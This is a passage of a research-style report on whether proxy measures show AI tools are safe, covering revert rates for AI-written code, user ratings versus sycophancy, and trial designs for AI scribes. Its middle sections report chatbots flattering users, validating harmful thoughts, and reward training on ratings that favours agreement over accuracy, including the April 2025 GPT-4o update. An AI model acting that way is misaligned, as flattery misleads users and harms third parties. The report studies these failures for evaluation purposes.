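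As a check on quality, He and colleagues counted reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, as they conclude, but they add that revert rates don't capture defects, incidents or maintainability problems.

Developers revert a change when they notice a problem, trace it to that change and decide to undo it. Revert rates are therefore good at detecting changes that crash the program within hours, but they miss vulnerabilities that nobody has found and faults that developers repair by writing new code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) describes a flaw introduced by Copilot that could have let an attacker run commands on a user's machine, which a developer later removed with an ordinary fix. Revert rates also don't measure severity, so a misaligned button and a deleted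 customer database can each count as one revert.

He and colleagues also looked for ordinary bug fixes. In the week after an AI-labelled pull request was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests. The author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so these developers may have been busier. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times while all pull requests grew 1.8 times, but the data do not show whether the fixes were for old bugs or new ones.

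A revert rate can also stay low because fewer people are looking for problems. At this company, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the work and may catch as many faults, but researchers have only begun to test them. Human comments also declined in public AI research projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that by June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 rate for AI-assisted code and to 46% for other code.

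*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, used records of whether a person or an AI tool had written each piece of code to compare the two. Developers reverted AI-generated changes about 10% less often than human ones, but the AI-generated changes had about 1.3 times as many findings from sanitizers, tools that catch errors such as misuse of memory while a program runs. Memory errors are a common source of exploitable vulnerabilities, so an evaluator who looked only at reverts would have missed a sign that the AI-generated code might be less safe.

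That warning may partly reflect the size of the changes. The median AI-generated change was 89 lines long, compared with 33 for human changes, and the sanitizer comparison does not adjust for this. Tools that inspect code without running it gave 6% fewer correctness and safety warnings per line for AI-generated code. AI-generated code could therefore be riskier per change but safer per line. Tran and colleagues conclude that Google's reviewers and automated checks catch the worst errors, which is less reassuring for a company with weaker checks.

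### Studies that looked for flaws

Several large comparisons suggest that AI-written changes are at least as reliable as human ones. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) found that developers reverted 1.1% of commits by the agent Claude Code and 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. For another agent, OpenHands, the agent's rate was higher than the human rate, at 1.38% against 1.03%. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs to the changes that caused them and found slightly fewer such changes in agents' pull requests than in human ones. In *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026), 3.45% of agents' patches contained a change that might break other software, compared with 7.40% of human patches.

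These studies did not assign work at random, and developers may give agents the easier jobs. Khosravani and Mockus also checked which commits came just before a bug fix in the same file, and found that fewer of them were AI commits than the AI share of all commits would predict. However, they counted only fixes made by people, so they would miss any bug that an agent introduced and later fixed, and more than half of Claude Code's commits looked like bug fixes.

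The evidence on maintainability is worse. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. The Cursor projects added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Automated warnings rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and these increases lasted.

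*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) found the same imbalance with coding agents. Commits rose by 36% and complexity by 35% in projects new to AI, while commits rose by only 3% and complexity by 43% in projects that already used an AI editor. Complexity in the projects with an AI editor was already elevated two months before they started using agents, so agents probably did not cause all of the increase.

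Complexity is also only a surrogate for safety. Complicated code is harder to check, so vulnerabilities could get through, but neither study counted them. A controlled experiment by Markus Borg's team, which He and colleagues cite, found no disadvantage when other developers later extended code written with AI.

The figures closest to harm come from Faros AI, a company that sells software for tracking developers' work. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review, reports the company's data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Incidents per pull request and bugs per developer both grew several times faster than output. This conflicts with the steady revert share at the company that doubled its output, though both findings could be right, since many incidents do not end in a revert. Trends over time in a vendor's data are also weak evidence that AI caused the incidents.

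### Harm per change and total harm

Most of these results describe the average change. What happens to users also depends on how many changes there are:

total harm = number of changes × average harm per change

Speed and safety can move in opposite directions. For example, if a company doubled its output with AI, it could have more outages overall even if each change were less likely to cause one.

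| Per month | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Chance that a change causes an outage | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Outages | 10 | 14 |

Each change is 30% less likely to cause an outage, but customers experience 40% more outages. If the chance per change had stayed at 0.10%, outages would have doubled to 20. To keep them at 10, the company would have to halve that chance.

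Similarly, He and colleagues estimate that, with AI use at the level the company they studied had reached in April 2026, each developer made 1.8 times as many pull requests and 1.4 times as many reverts as without AI. Reverts therefore fell by about a fifth as a share of pull requests, even though their number rose.

A lower rate of problems per change can reduce the total even when output grows. If a team switched from human commits to Claude Code's and its revert rate fell from 1.6% to 1.1%, total reverts would fall unless output grew by more than 45% (1.6 / 1.1 = 1.45). If the rate of potential breaking changes fell from 7.40% to 3.45%, output could more than double before their total rose.

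The result also depends on whether flaws are counted per commit or per release. In the GitHub data, commits grew by a factor of 2.8 and releases by a factor of 1.3. If flaws per commit stayed the same and all the extra commits went into releases, each release that customers install would contain about 2.2 times as many flaws (2.8 / 1.3). A developer could still truthfully report that AI had not made commits any worse.

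A manager deciding whether a person or an agent should write the next change needs to know the harm per change. Customers and the engineers who repair outages care more about the total harm. But a higher total doesn't show that the faster company made a bad choice, because the extra changes may also have benefits, including better security.

Faster work reduces the number of vulnerabilities if changes remove more than they introduce, and increases it if they introduce more than they remove. For example, if every 1,000 changes introduce 10 vulnerabilities and remove 12, making 2,000 changes instead of 1,000 doubles the net reduction from 2 to 4. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) found that AI had a larger share in fixing vulnerabilities than in introducing them in every programming language studied. This is some evidence that changes made with AI remove more vulnerabilities than they introduce,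 though it does not show how serious the remaining ones were.

The same study attributes more than 75% of vulnerabilities to humans. That is little evidence of whose code is safer without knowing how much of the code humans wrote. If they wrote 90% of it, AI's code would have the higher rate. Totals for AI alone are also easy to misread. Intelligibberish's *AI Coding Tools Are Flooding Open Source With Security Holes* reports that researchers at Georgia Tech traced 6 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to AI-generated code in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March. The increase may mean that AI-generated code became more dangerous, that there was more of it, or that the researchers became better at recognising it.

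Some companies could already measure both outages per change and total outages. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large company whose engineers submit tens of thousands of pull requests a day and trace outages to the changes that caused them. The company used to ban all changes during busy periods like the holidays, which lowered the total risk without making any single change safer. If it also recorded which changes AI had written, as Google does, it could compare outages per change for AI and human code of similar size and purpose, and report the monthly total. Vulnerabilities would need a longer follow-up, because an attacker may not exploit one until years after a developer merged the code.

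## Does user satisfaction show that an AI assistant is safe?

When a chatbot gives someone bad advice about a marriage or a loan, its developer seldom learns how things turned out. The developer does learn whether the user liked the answer, and may be tempted to use that to judge whether the answer helped.

Developers measure satisfaction by having users click a thumbs up or thumbs down under an answer, rate a whole conversation, or choose the better of two answers. They also track *retention*, the share of users who come back. Each measure has its own bias. Thumbs ratings come only from people who bother to click, and retention rises when an assistant is useful but also when a lonely user comes to depend on it.

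Developers also train models on user satisfaction, unlike minutes per note. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the developer adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company chooses reward signals by considering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. Before a release, it also runs an A/B test on a small number of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and usage. The company can therefore use the same kind of feedback to train a model and to help decide whether to release it.

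### How training on ratings can break the link

At first, ratings may be a fair guide to accuracy, because users mark down answers that they can see are wrong. But users also like it when an assistant agrees with them. Training on ratings reinforces whatever raises them, and agreeing may be easier for a model to learn than giving better advice. Higher ratings may then reflect more agreement instead of better answers. When people make a measure their target, it tends to stop being a good measure. This tendency is known as *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

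The numbers in this example are invented.

| Per 1,000 answers | Before training on ratings | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 800 | 700 |
| Accurate answers that users approve | 560 (70%) | 560 (80%) |
| Inaccurate answers | 200 | 300 |
| Inaccurate answers that users approve | 80 (40%) | 225 (75%) |
| All answers that users approve | 640 (64%) | 785 (78.5%) |

Approval rises by 14.5 percentage points while accuracy falls by 10. The ratings have also become a worse test of accuracy, because the approval rate for accurate answers is now only 5 points higher than for inaccurate ones, down from 30. An A/B test that counted thumbs-up ratings would favour the new version. To find the problem, the developer would need a measure not used in training, such as expert review of the answers.

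Companies developed antiarrhythmics because the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, so they were also selecting on a surrogate, but only once for each drug. Training repeats the selection over a huge number of answers, which creates many more chances to raise the score without helping the user.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI says it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery by an AI *sycophancy*.

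The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an added reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. The company called this an early assessment and did not estimate how much each change contributed, so the episode is suggestive but not conclusive evidence that training on ratings makes a model flatter people.

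OpenAI's release of a sycophantic model is evidence that user satisfaction can be high even when a model has a safety problem. The new version did well in tests on fixed sets of questions, and users in the A/B test liked it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before its release said that its behaviour felt slightly off, though they did not explicitly name sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and its safety tests focused on malicious users. It released the model on the basis of the good test results, despite the expert testers' concerns.

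OpenAI monitored the release over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It has not said how users in the A/B test rated the update or how many people were harmed. The episode therefore shows that users' approval did not reveal behaviour that the company later considered a safety concern, but it does not show how much harm that behaviour did.

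OpenAI then changed its release process. It said it would test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try new versions early. It also promised to treat faults such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B test results are good. This last promise matters most because it means that popularity with users is no longer enough to justify a release.

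### What flattering advice does to people

The most direct evidence that ratings and good judgement can diverge comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which reports three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On a seven-point scale, those with the flattering chatbot ended up about one point more convinced that they were in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, participants rated flattering answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

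Refusing to apologise is only a fault if an apology is due, and nobody knew who was to blame in these real conflicts. The other two experiments dealt with this by using dilemmas from an online forum where readers had judged that the person asking was in the wrong. The effects on participants' judgement were larger in those two experiments. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% apologised or admitted fault after flattering advice, compared with 75% after critical advice.

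None of the three experiments included a neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may come from the critical one making people more contrite. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did include one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In their experiment with 1,099 people, one flattering conversation did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues measured different things, so both sets of results can be right, but flattery may do less damage when the alternative is neutral advice.

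Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Most of them had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest had none. Participants found the flattering chatbot more helpful than the neutral one and felt better understood by it. But they became slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, scoring 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. The satisfaction measure was exploratory, and they spent no less time with other people.

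The trial also gives a reason to doubt one of OpenAI's remedies for sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the update, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would work if people tired of flattery, but the trial's participants did not tire of it over three weeks, and they increasingly felt that the flattering chatbot understood them.

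Users can also give similar ratings to assistants that differ greatly in accuracy. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four sets of instructions and measured how often each version still had the right answer after a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong one. They then had 200 people each discuss three policy questions with one of the four versions and rate it on a five-point scale.

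| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Satisfaction, relative to the version told to put accuracy first |
|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 81.9% | n/a |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.64 |
| Mildly flattering | 44.7% | +0.47 |
| Strongly flattering | 8.7% | +0.52 |

The most accurate version got the lowest ratings. Participants were about as satisfied with the strongly flattering version as with the ordinary one, although the flattering version gave up nearly all its correct answers in the accuracy test. That test used factual questions, while the discussions were about opinions, so participants never saw most of these errors and might have given lower ratings if they had. In a separate experiment, 198 people revised emails with help from one of the four versions, and the quality of the final emails was about the same with all of them.

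A user may even rate an assistant lower for being right. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes a novice working on a machine-learning problem who was sure his model was not overfitting (matching its training data too closely to work on new data). The less flattering of two chatbots told him it was overfitting, but he did not believe this and rated the chatbot as unreliable.

### When ratings and outcomes agree

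User satisfaction is not always misleading. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill or sharing money with a stranger. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned no AI, an ordinary chatbot, or a chatbot instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

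Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet it improved decisions, making errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller than without AI on tasks with a correct answer. The more flattering version seemed to help less, though that difference was not always statistically significant. Participants rated it 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 lower for enjoyment on five-point scales, so the ratings here slightly favoured the better chatbot.

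Participants' certainty about their decisions rose more with the flattering chatbot than with the ordinary one, so an evaluator who relied on that measure would have picked the wrong chatbot.

This experiment also complicates the case against flattery, because a chatbot can flatter people and still tell them something useful. Sycophancy scores, like those OpenAI said it would add to its release process, are therefore also surrogates for harm, though closer ones than thumbs-up ratings.

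The experiments are easier to reconcile if people like about as much agreement as ordinary assistants already give. Naveed and Fain found that extra flattery did not raise an assistant's ratings, but that much less flattery lowered them by 0.64 points. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that extra flattery did not raise ratings. A developer who followed the ratings would then have little reason to add flattery but a strong reason not to remove it. The GPT-4o update fits this less well because users in the A/B test liked the more sycophantic version, though they may have been responding to other improvements in the same update.

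### Do satisfied patients live longer?

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012), a well-known medical study, covered 51,946 adults who had answered a national American health survey, with mortality data for more than 36,000 of them. The Hospitalist reports that the most satisfied patients had a 26% greater risk of dying than the least satisfied. They also had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission and cost 9% more to treat.

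One possible explanation is that doctors please patients by agreeing to tests and drugs they don't need, some of which do harm. That would closely parallel a flattering chatbot. But *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings* found that doctors who provided more low-value care did not get meaningfully better ratings from their patients. That study was also correlational, but it counts against this explanation.

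Illness might also explain the result. Seriously ill people see their doctors often and may come to value them more, and they are also more likely to die. Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012), in *Satisfied to Death*, gave several methodological reasons why the finding might be spurious. The direction of the bias is hard to predict. In a survey of 10,157 Americans, *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction* found higher satisfaction among healthier people, so satisfied patients should live longer. But it also found higher satisfaction among people with higher medical costs, who may be sicker than they report.

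Other studies found the reverse of Fenton's result. *Elements of patient satisfaction*, a review, cites a study by Boulding's team in which satisfaction with hospital care and discharge planning was associated with fewer readmissions within 30 days. According to *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings*, Tsai's team found that major surgery cost Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, $2,698 less at hospitals with higher satisfaction, mainly because patients needed less care afterwards and fewer were readmitted. *Racial and ethnic disparities in self-reported general and mental health status* cites a lung cancer study in which White, Hispanic and Asian patients who reported better experiences with their specialists were less likely to die.

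These are only correlations, so they can't validate satisfaction as a surrogate for safety. Some are positive and others are negative, so a hospital can't assume that its satisfied patients are its safest.

### Which harms do ratings reveal?

Satisfaction is good evidence that people find a tool acceptable and are willing to use it. This matters for safety because a tool can't protect anyone if people ignore it, as when the Danish dispatchers disregarded correct alerts about cardiac arrests. Similarly, users don't benefit from an accurate assistant if they abandon it for a flattering one.

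Developers would therefore like to know whether users dislike the disagreement itself or only the way an assistant expresses it. Naveed and Fain could not separate the two. Cheng and colleagues varied the style of the answers and found that a warmer, more human style did not significantly change participants' ratings of answer quality. This suggests that the disagreement itself lowers ratings, so a warmer style may not be enough to make an accurate assistant popular.

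Whether ratings can reveal a harm depends on who suffers it and whether that person can recognise it.

| Harm | Example | Effect on the user's rating | What to measure instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user notices it | A chatbot invents a train time and the user misses an interview | Falls, if the user goes back to rate the answer | Complaints, read one by one |
| The user can't see it | A user becomes surer of a false belief about a medicine | May rise | The user's decisions, checked against the facts |
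| It falls on someone else | A man decides that he owes his sister no apology | May rise | What happens to the sister |

Individual complaints are more useful than averages for harms that users notice. User feedback was among the signals that led OpenAI to withdraw the GPT-4o update within days, although the average user in the A/B test had liked it. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), about 9% of the user discussions studied raised serious concerns about sycophancy, such as ChatGPT validating harmful thoughts. This share of discussions doesn't show how many users came to harm, but a developer could have learned what to look for by reading them.

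Evaluators can learn more from users by asking specifically about flattery and uncritical agreement. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people who answered such questions could easily tell highly sycophantic chatbots from less sycophantic ones, with average scores 2.32 standard deviations apart. But people notice flattery more easily than they notice its effect on their own judgement. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair.

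User questionnaires will not reveal harm to the other person in a dispute, such as a user's sister, because nobody asks that person. Cheng and colleagues came closest to measuring this harm by reading the letters that participants wrote to the other person, but those disputes were imaginary. A stronger study would randomise people with a current dispute to different chatbots and, with everyone's consent, ask the other person a month later whether the two had made up.

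## How can safety be tested when harm is rare and waiting is costly?

An evaluator who counts harm directly doesn't need a surrogate, but she may need a very large number of cases. In the invented scribe trial described earlier, 2.2% of the notes clinicians wrote alone contained a harmful error. Suppose a hospital will adopt a scribe only if a trial can rule out a rise of more than 0.5 percentage points in that rate. This is a *non-inferiority trial*, and 0.5 points is its *non-inferiority margin*, the largest worsening the hospital agrees in advance to tolerate.

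### How many notes would it take?

The scribe passes if the whole confidence interval for the change in the error rate lies below the margin. By the standard formula, the hospital needs

notes per group = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2 × 0.022 × 0.978 / 0.005² ≈ 18,100

The 1.96 sets a 2.5% limit on the chance of passing a scribe that really adds 0.5 percentage points to the error rate. The 1.28 gives a scribe that adds no errors a 90% chance of passing. Multiplying 0.022 by 0.978 gives the variance of an outcome that occurs in 2.2% of notes, and the 2 accounts for chance variation in both groups. The formula divides by the square of the margin, so a hospital that halved the margin would need four times as many notes.

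This calculation treats every note as independent, but a careless clinician's notes tend to share her faults. *Determining the sample size for a cluster-randomised trial using knowledge elicitation* explains that people in the same cluster often have similar outcomes, partly because of shared influences that nobody measured. Here the cluster is the clinician. The *intracluster correlation* is 0 if notes by the same clinician are no more alike than other notes, and 1 if they all have the same result. If the hospital randomises clinicians, reads 100 notes from each and finds a correlation of 0.02, then

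design effect = 1 + (100 − 1) × 0.02 = 2.98

notes per group = 18,100 × 2.98 ≈ 54,000

That is 540 clinicians in each group. The required sample size depends heavily on the correlation. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives a typical range of 0.01 to 0.10 for teaching at clinical sites, which would put the requirement between 36,000 and 197,000 notes. Harmful errors might cluster less than educational results do, but researchers would have to check.

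Reading fewer notes from each clinician and including more clinicians reduces the total number of notes needed. With 20 notes from each of 1,250 clinicians, the total falls to about 25,000 per group. With fewer than about 360 clinicians per group, no number of notes would be enough, and the UCLA trial had fewer than that in all three groups combined.

The trial also has to be larger if clinicians often leave the scribe switched off, as the UCLA physicians did in about 70% of visits. If a scribe adds 0.5 points to the error rate of the notes it drafts, but drafts only 30% of them, the rate for the whole group rises by 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 points. To rule out this smaller rise, the hospital needs (0.5 / 0.15)² ≈ 11 times as many notes. That is about 201,000 notes per group, or about 600,000 after allowing for clustering.

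Comparing only the scribed notes with the control group's notes would no longer be a random comparison, because clinicians choose when to use a scribe, perhaps for simpler visits. A better design randomizes whether the scribe switches on after a clinician has decided to use it for a visit. Every visit in the trial is then one in which the clinician wanted the scribe, so unused software doesn't dilute the effect. Each clinician also serves as her own comparison, which removes most of the extra notes that clustering requires and brings the sample size back to roughly 18,100 notes per group. However, clinicians who are used to a scribe may write worse notes without it, which would make the scribe look safer than it is.

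### What can a trial conclude if nobody was harmed?

Small studies often report that no patient came to harm. If each visit has a probability *p* of causing a serious injury, the chance of seeing none in *n* visits is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

highest plausible rate = 3 / n

Under the statistical *rule of three*, an evaluator who sees no injuries in 3,000 visits can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, she needs 30,000 visits without an injury.

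Most trials of generative AI in medicine are far smaller. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 of them and found a median of 100 participants. If 50 people use the AI and none is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be about 6%.

The rule covers only harms that somebody would have noticed. It also puts an upper bound on the total rate of harm, not on the increase over usual care. Suppose one visit in 1,000 leads to a serious injury without the tool, and the tool doubles that rate. There is still a 37% chance of seeing no serious injuries in 500 visits with the tool.

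### How much extra harm is tolerable?

Choosing the margin is a judgement about values. *Superiority and non-inferiority* argues that it should be the smallest difference that matters clinically, which investigators can find by asking expert clinicians and patients. For a scribe, patients should have a large say, because clinicians save time while patients bear the consequences of errors.

Published non-inferiority margins are often wide. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* covers 114 trials, 58 of which set the margin as a difference between two percentages. The typical margin among those 58 was 8 percentage points, and the smallest was 0.5. With an 8-point margin, a scribe could raise the rate of harmful errors from 2.2% to about 10% and still pass. The hospital's 0.5-point margin matches the smallest in the review, but it allows a 23% increase over the 2.2% rate, which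 is slightly more than the review's median margin of 20% of the control group's rate. Investigators should therefore state the margin in both absolute and relative terms.

Trials with wider margins need fewer patients. *artbin*, a guide to sample-size software, includes a trial with 90% survival and a 5-point margin that needs only 457 patients in each group. However, that trial also allows a higher risk of error in both directions than the scribe trial does.

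The hospital may also have misjudged the control group's rate. If clinicians turn out to make harmful errors in only 1.1% of notes, a margin of 0.5 percentage points permits a 45% rise. *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials* warns that investigators who change the margin after seeing the data are more likely to accept a treatment that is too harmful, unless they correct for the change. They can instead write down beforehand how the margin will vary with the control group's rate.

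The sample size calculation also assumes that the scribe makes no difference to errors. If it lowers the rate to 2.0%, about 8,800 notes per group are enough to rule out the 0.5-point rise. If it raises the rate to 2.4%, an increase the hospital has said it would tolerate, the trial needs about 52,500 per group.

The Swedish trial of breast screening shows that investigators can apply a margin to an outcome close to patients' health. They accepted up to a 20% relative increase in interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit is just under the margin of 1.20, so AI passed. Together with the lighter reading workload, this is good evidence that AI saved work without an unacceptable rise in interval cancers.

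AI passed only narrowly, however. If the same number of interval cancers had been split evenly between the groups, the upper end of the confidence interval would have been about 1.35, and AI would have failed despite the size of the trial.

The investigators checked for danger before the interval cancer results were available. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, they analysed the first 80,033 women and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 at screening with AI and 5.1 without, which they presented as evidence that detection had not declined. The detection rate is a surrogate, but a large fall would have been a reason to stop.

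### Designs that a hospital could use

A hospital running a trial of an AI scribe can make time saved the primary outcome and add a non-inferiority margin for safety. The scribe then succeeds only if clinicians finish notes faster and the error rate stays within the margin. If a fast and harmless scribe has a 90% chance of passing each test, and the results are independent, it has an 81% chance of passing both.

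Such a trial has to be large enough to test safety. About 53 notes per group are enough to confirm the hypothetical scribe's gain in speed, but with that few notes the hospital could not rule out a five-percentage-point rise in harmful errors, even if both groups had the same error rate in the trial.

Software can log the time spent on every note, but people have to find the errors. At ten minutes per note, an audit of 36,200 notes would take about 6,000 hours, more than three years of full-time work for one reader, so readers should check a random sample from each group. They should compare the notes with recordings of the visits, without knowing which notes the scribe drafted. Scribes have a recognisable style, so the investigators should put all the notes into one format. They should also ask readers to guess who wrote each note, because mostly correct guesses would show that the audit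 was not really blind.

Auditors can read fewer notes if they sample more heavily from visits where mistakes are most dangerous. Suppose a fifth of visits lead to a change in medication, and these account for 70% of harmful errors. If auditors take 42% of their sample from those visits and weight the results to represent all visits, they need about 13,300 notes per group instead of 18,100. They should identify these visits from pharmacy records, because a faulty note might omit the new drug.

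Counting a more common kind of error reduces the required sample size much further. If 20% of notes contain any clinically significant mistake, a 5-percentage-point margin requires about 1,350 notes per group. But many of those mistakes would never hurt anyone, so this count is a less direct surrogate for injury.

A health system that can't install a tool everywhere at once can randomize the order, as in the Wisconsin scribe trial and the Saudi trial of sepsis alerts. Nobody is permanently denied the tool, so this design is easier to accept than a trial that withholds it. But because more clinicians get the tool over time, analysts have to separate its effect from those of winter illness, new staff and software updates. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* notes that sample-size formulas exist for such designs, but that researchers may lack good estimates of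 the inputs.

Investigators can sometimes reuse patients from an earlier trial. Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, propose a design called BRIDGE for AI models that flag high-risk patients for extra care. The old and new versions of a model usually flag some of the same patients. If an earlier trial randomised those patients to extra or usual care, their results are also evidence about the new version. Investigators then recruit mainly patients whom only the new version flags, and combine the two groups:

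effect = share flagged by both × effect in those patients + share flagged only by the new version × effect in those patients

Nercessian and colleagues simulated a trial in which high-risk women receive an additional MRI scan. An older model flagged 46.6% of the women whom a new model placed in the top 5% for risk. The investigators could therefore reuse 9,503 records and recruit 10,889 women instead of 20,392, saving about $2.85 million in scans. The overlap was only 2.5% with another model trained to assess breast density instead of cancer risk.

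Reuse is valid only if patients in the old trial would have had the same care and outcomes in the new one. Nercessian and colleagues say investigators should check that the two trials have similar patients, measure outcomes in the same way and involve clinicians who follow the model's advice to the same extent. For example, if more high-risk women now take tamoxifen, which helps prevent breast cancer, the old trial may overstate how many will develop the disease.

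BRIDGE doesn't transfer directly to scribes, because two versions will seldom write identical notes. But a hospital with permission to keep recordings could run the new version on old visits and audit its drafts. It would still need new evidence about how many errors clinicians catch, because no clinician would have reviewed those drafts during a real working day.

Random audits should continue after release because an update can make a tool less safe. Suppose staff read 200 random notes a month and investigate whenever ten or more contain a harmful error. If the error rate stays at 2.2%, they will investigate a false alarm in less than 2% of months. If an update doubles the rate, they have a nearly 40% chance of noticing in a given month and about a 77% chance within three months. An audit this small is unlikely to detect a rise of 0.5 percentage points quickly, so it can't replace the original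 trial.

### The case for deciding sooner

The Swedish investigators enrolled the first woman in April 2021 and published their result on interval cancers in January 2026. Developers may replace a language model several times in that period. Nercessian and colleagues argue that a full trial of every version is unaffordable and impractical, and that requiring one might discourage hospitals from running trials at all.

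Delaying a tool that works also harms patients. If the estimate from the Kenyan clinics is right, each year without AI Consult would mean many thousands of treatment errors that it could have prevented. Existing practice causes harm too, and doctors began typing their own notes without a non-inferiority trial. A hospital that rejects an AI scribe because of its errors should also count the errors in the notes its doctors write now.

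Some tools can do so little damage that requiring drug-style proof of safety would be wasteful. If software drafts an appointment reminder with the wrong time, the patient can usually rebook. Outcome trials are also often infeasible for preventive treatments and low-risk patients, the Duke Clinical Research Institute reports, because showing a benefit might take decades. But a low risk per visit can still add up. An AI scribe that caused one extra serious injury per 100,000 visits would cause 25 in a health system that used it for 2.5 million visits.

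The strength of these arguments depends on how long a trial takes to give an answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new tool has an 80% chance of preventing 10 serious injuries a year and a 20% chance of causing 30. On average, it prevents two injuries a year (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30). A trial would show whether the tool prevents or causes injuries, and the hospital would then give it to everyone or drop it. The table shows the expected number of injuries prevented over five years.

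| Policy | Trial takes one year | Trial takes four years |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the tool now, and nobody measures harm | 10 | 10 |
| The hospital waits for a trial elsewhere | 32 | 8 |
| A random half of clinicians get the tool during the trial | 33 | 12 |

Waiting for a one-year trial is much better than adopting the tool without measuring harm, but waiting for a four-year trial is slightly worse. Randomised rollout is best in both cases because some patients benefit while the hospital learns. Randomised rollout keeps this advantage only if the tool seems beneficial on average beforehand. If the chance that the tool is bad were 30%, the hospital should expect it to cause two injuries a year and would do better to wait.

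Knowing that the tool saves time would not change the 80% and 20% unless someone had shown that faster tools tend to be safer. Time saved is still a benefit that can justify adopting the tool when weighed against the possible harm.

### What happened when regulators decided sooner?

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, at the height of the AIDS epidemic (Institute for Progress, *Proxy Praxis*, 2025). The agency first approves a drug based on a surrogate measure that is reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit, and expects a confirmatory trial later.

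HIV drugs are the best argument for letting patients use a treatment while researchers check whether a surrogate measure, such as viral load, predicts outcomes. Patients urgently needed treatment and had few alternatives. AIDS and death were also common enough for researchers to check viral load against them within a few years, and patients had access to the drugs in the meantime.

The record in cancer is more mixed. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2024) describes a study led by Ian Liu of 46 accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had demonstrated a clinical benefit for 43%, yet the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval, so at least nine drugs must have won regular approval without a demonstrated clinical benefit. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports that another 22% of the 46 left the market,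 and the remaining 15% still had trials running after a median of 6.3 years.

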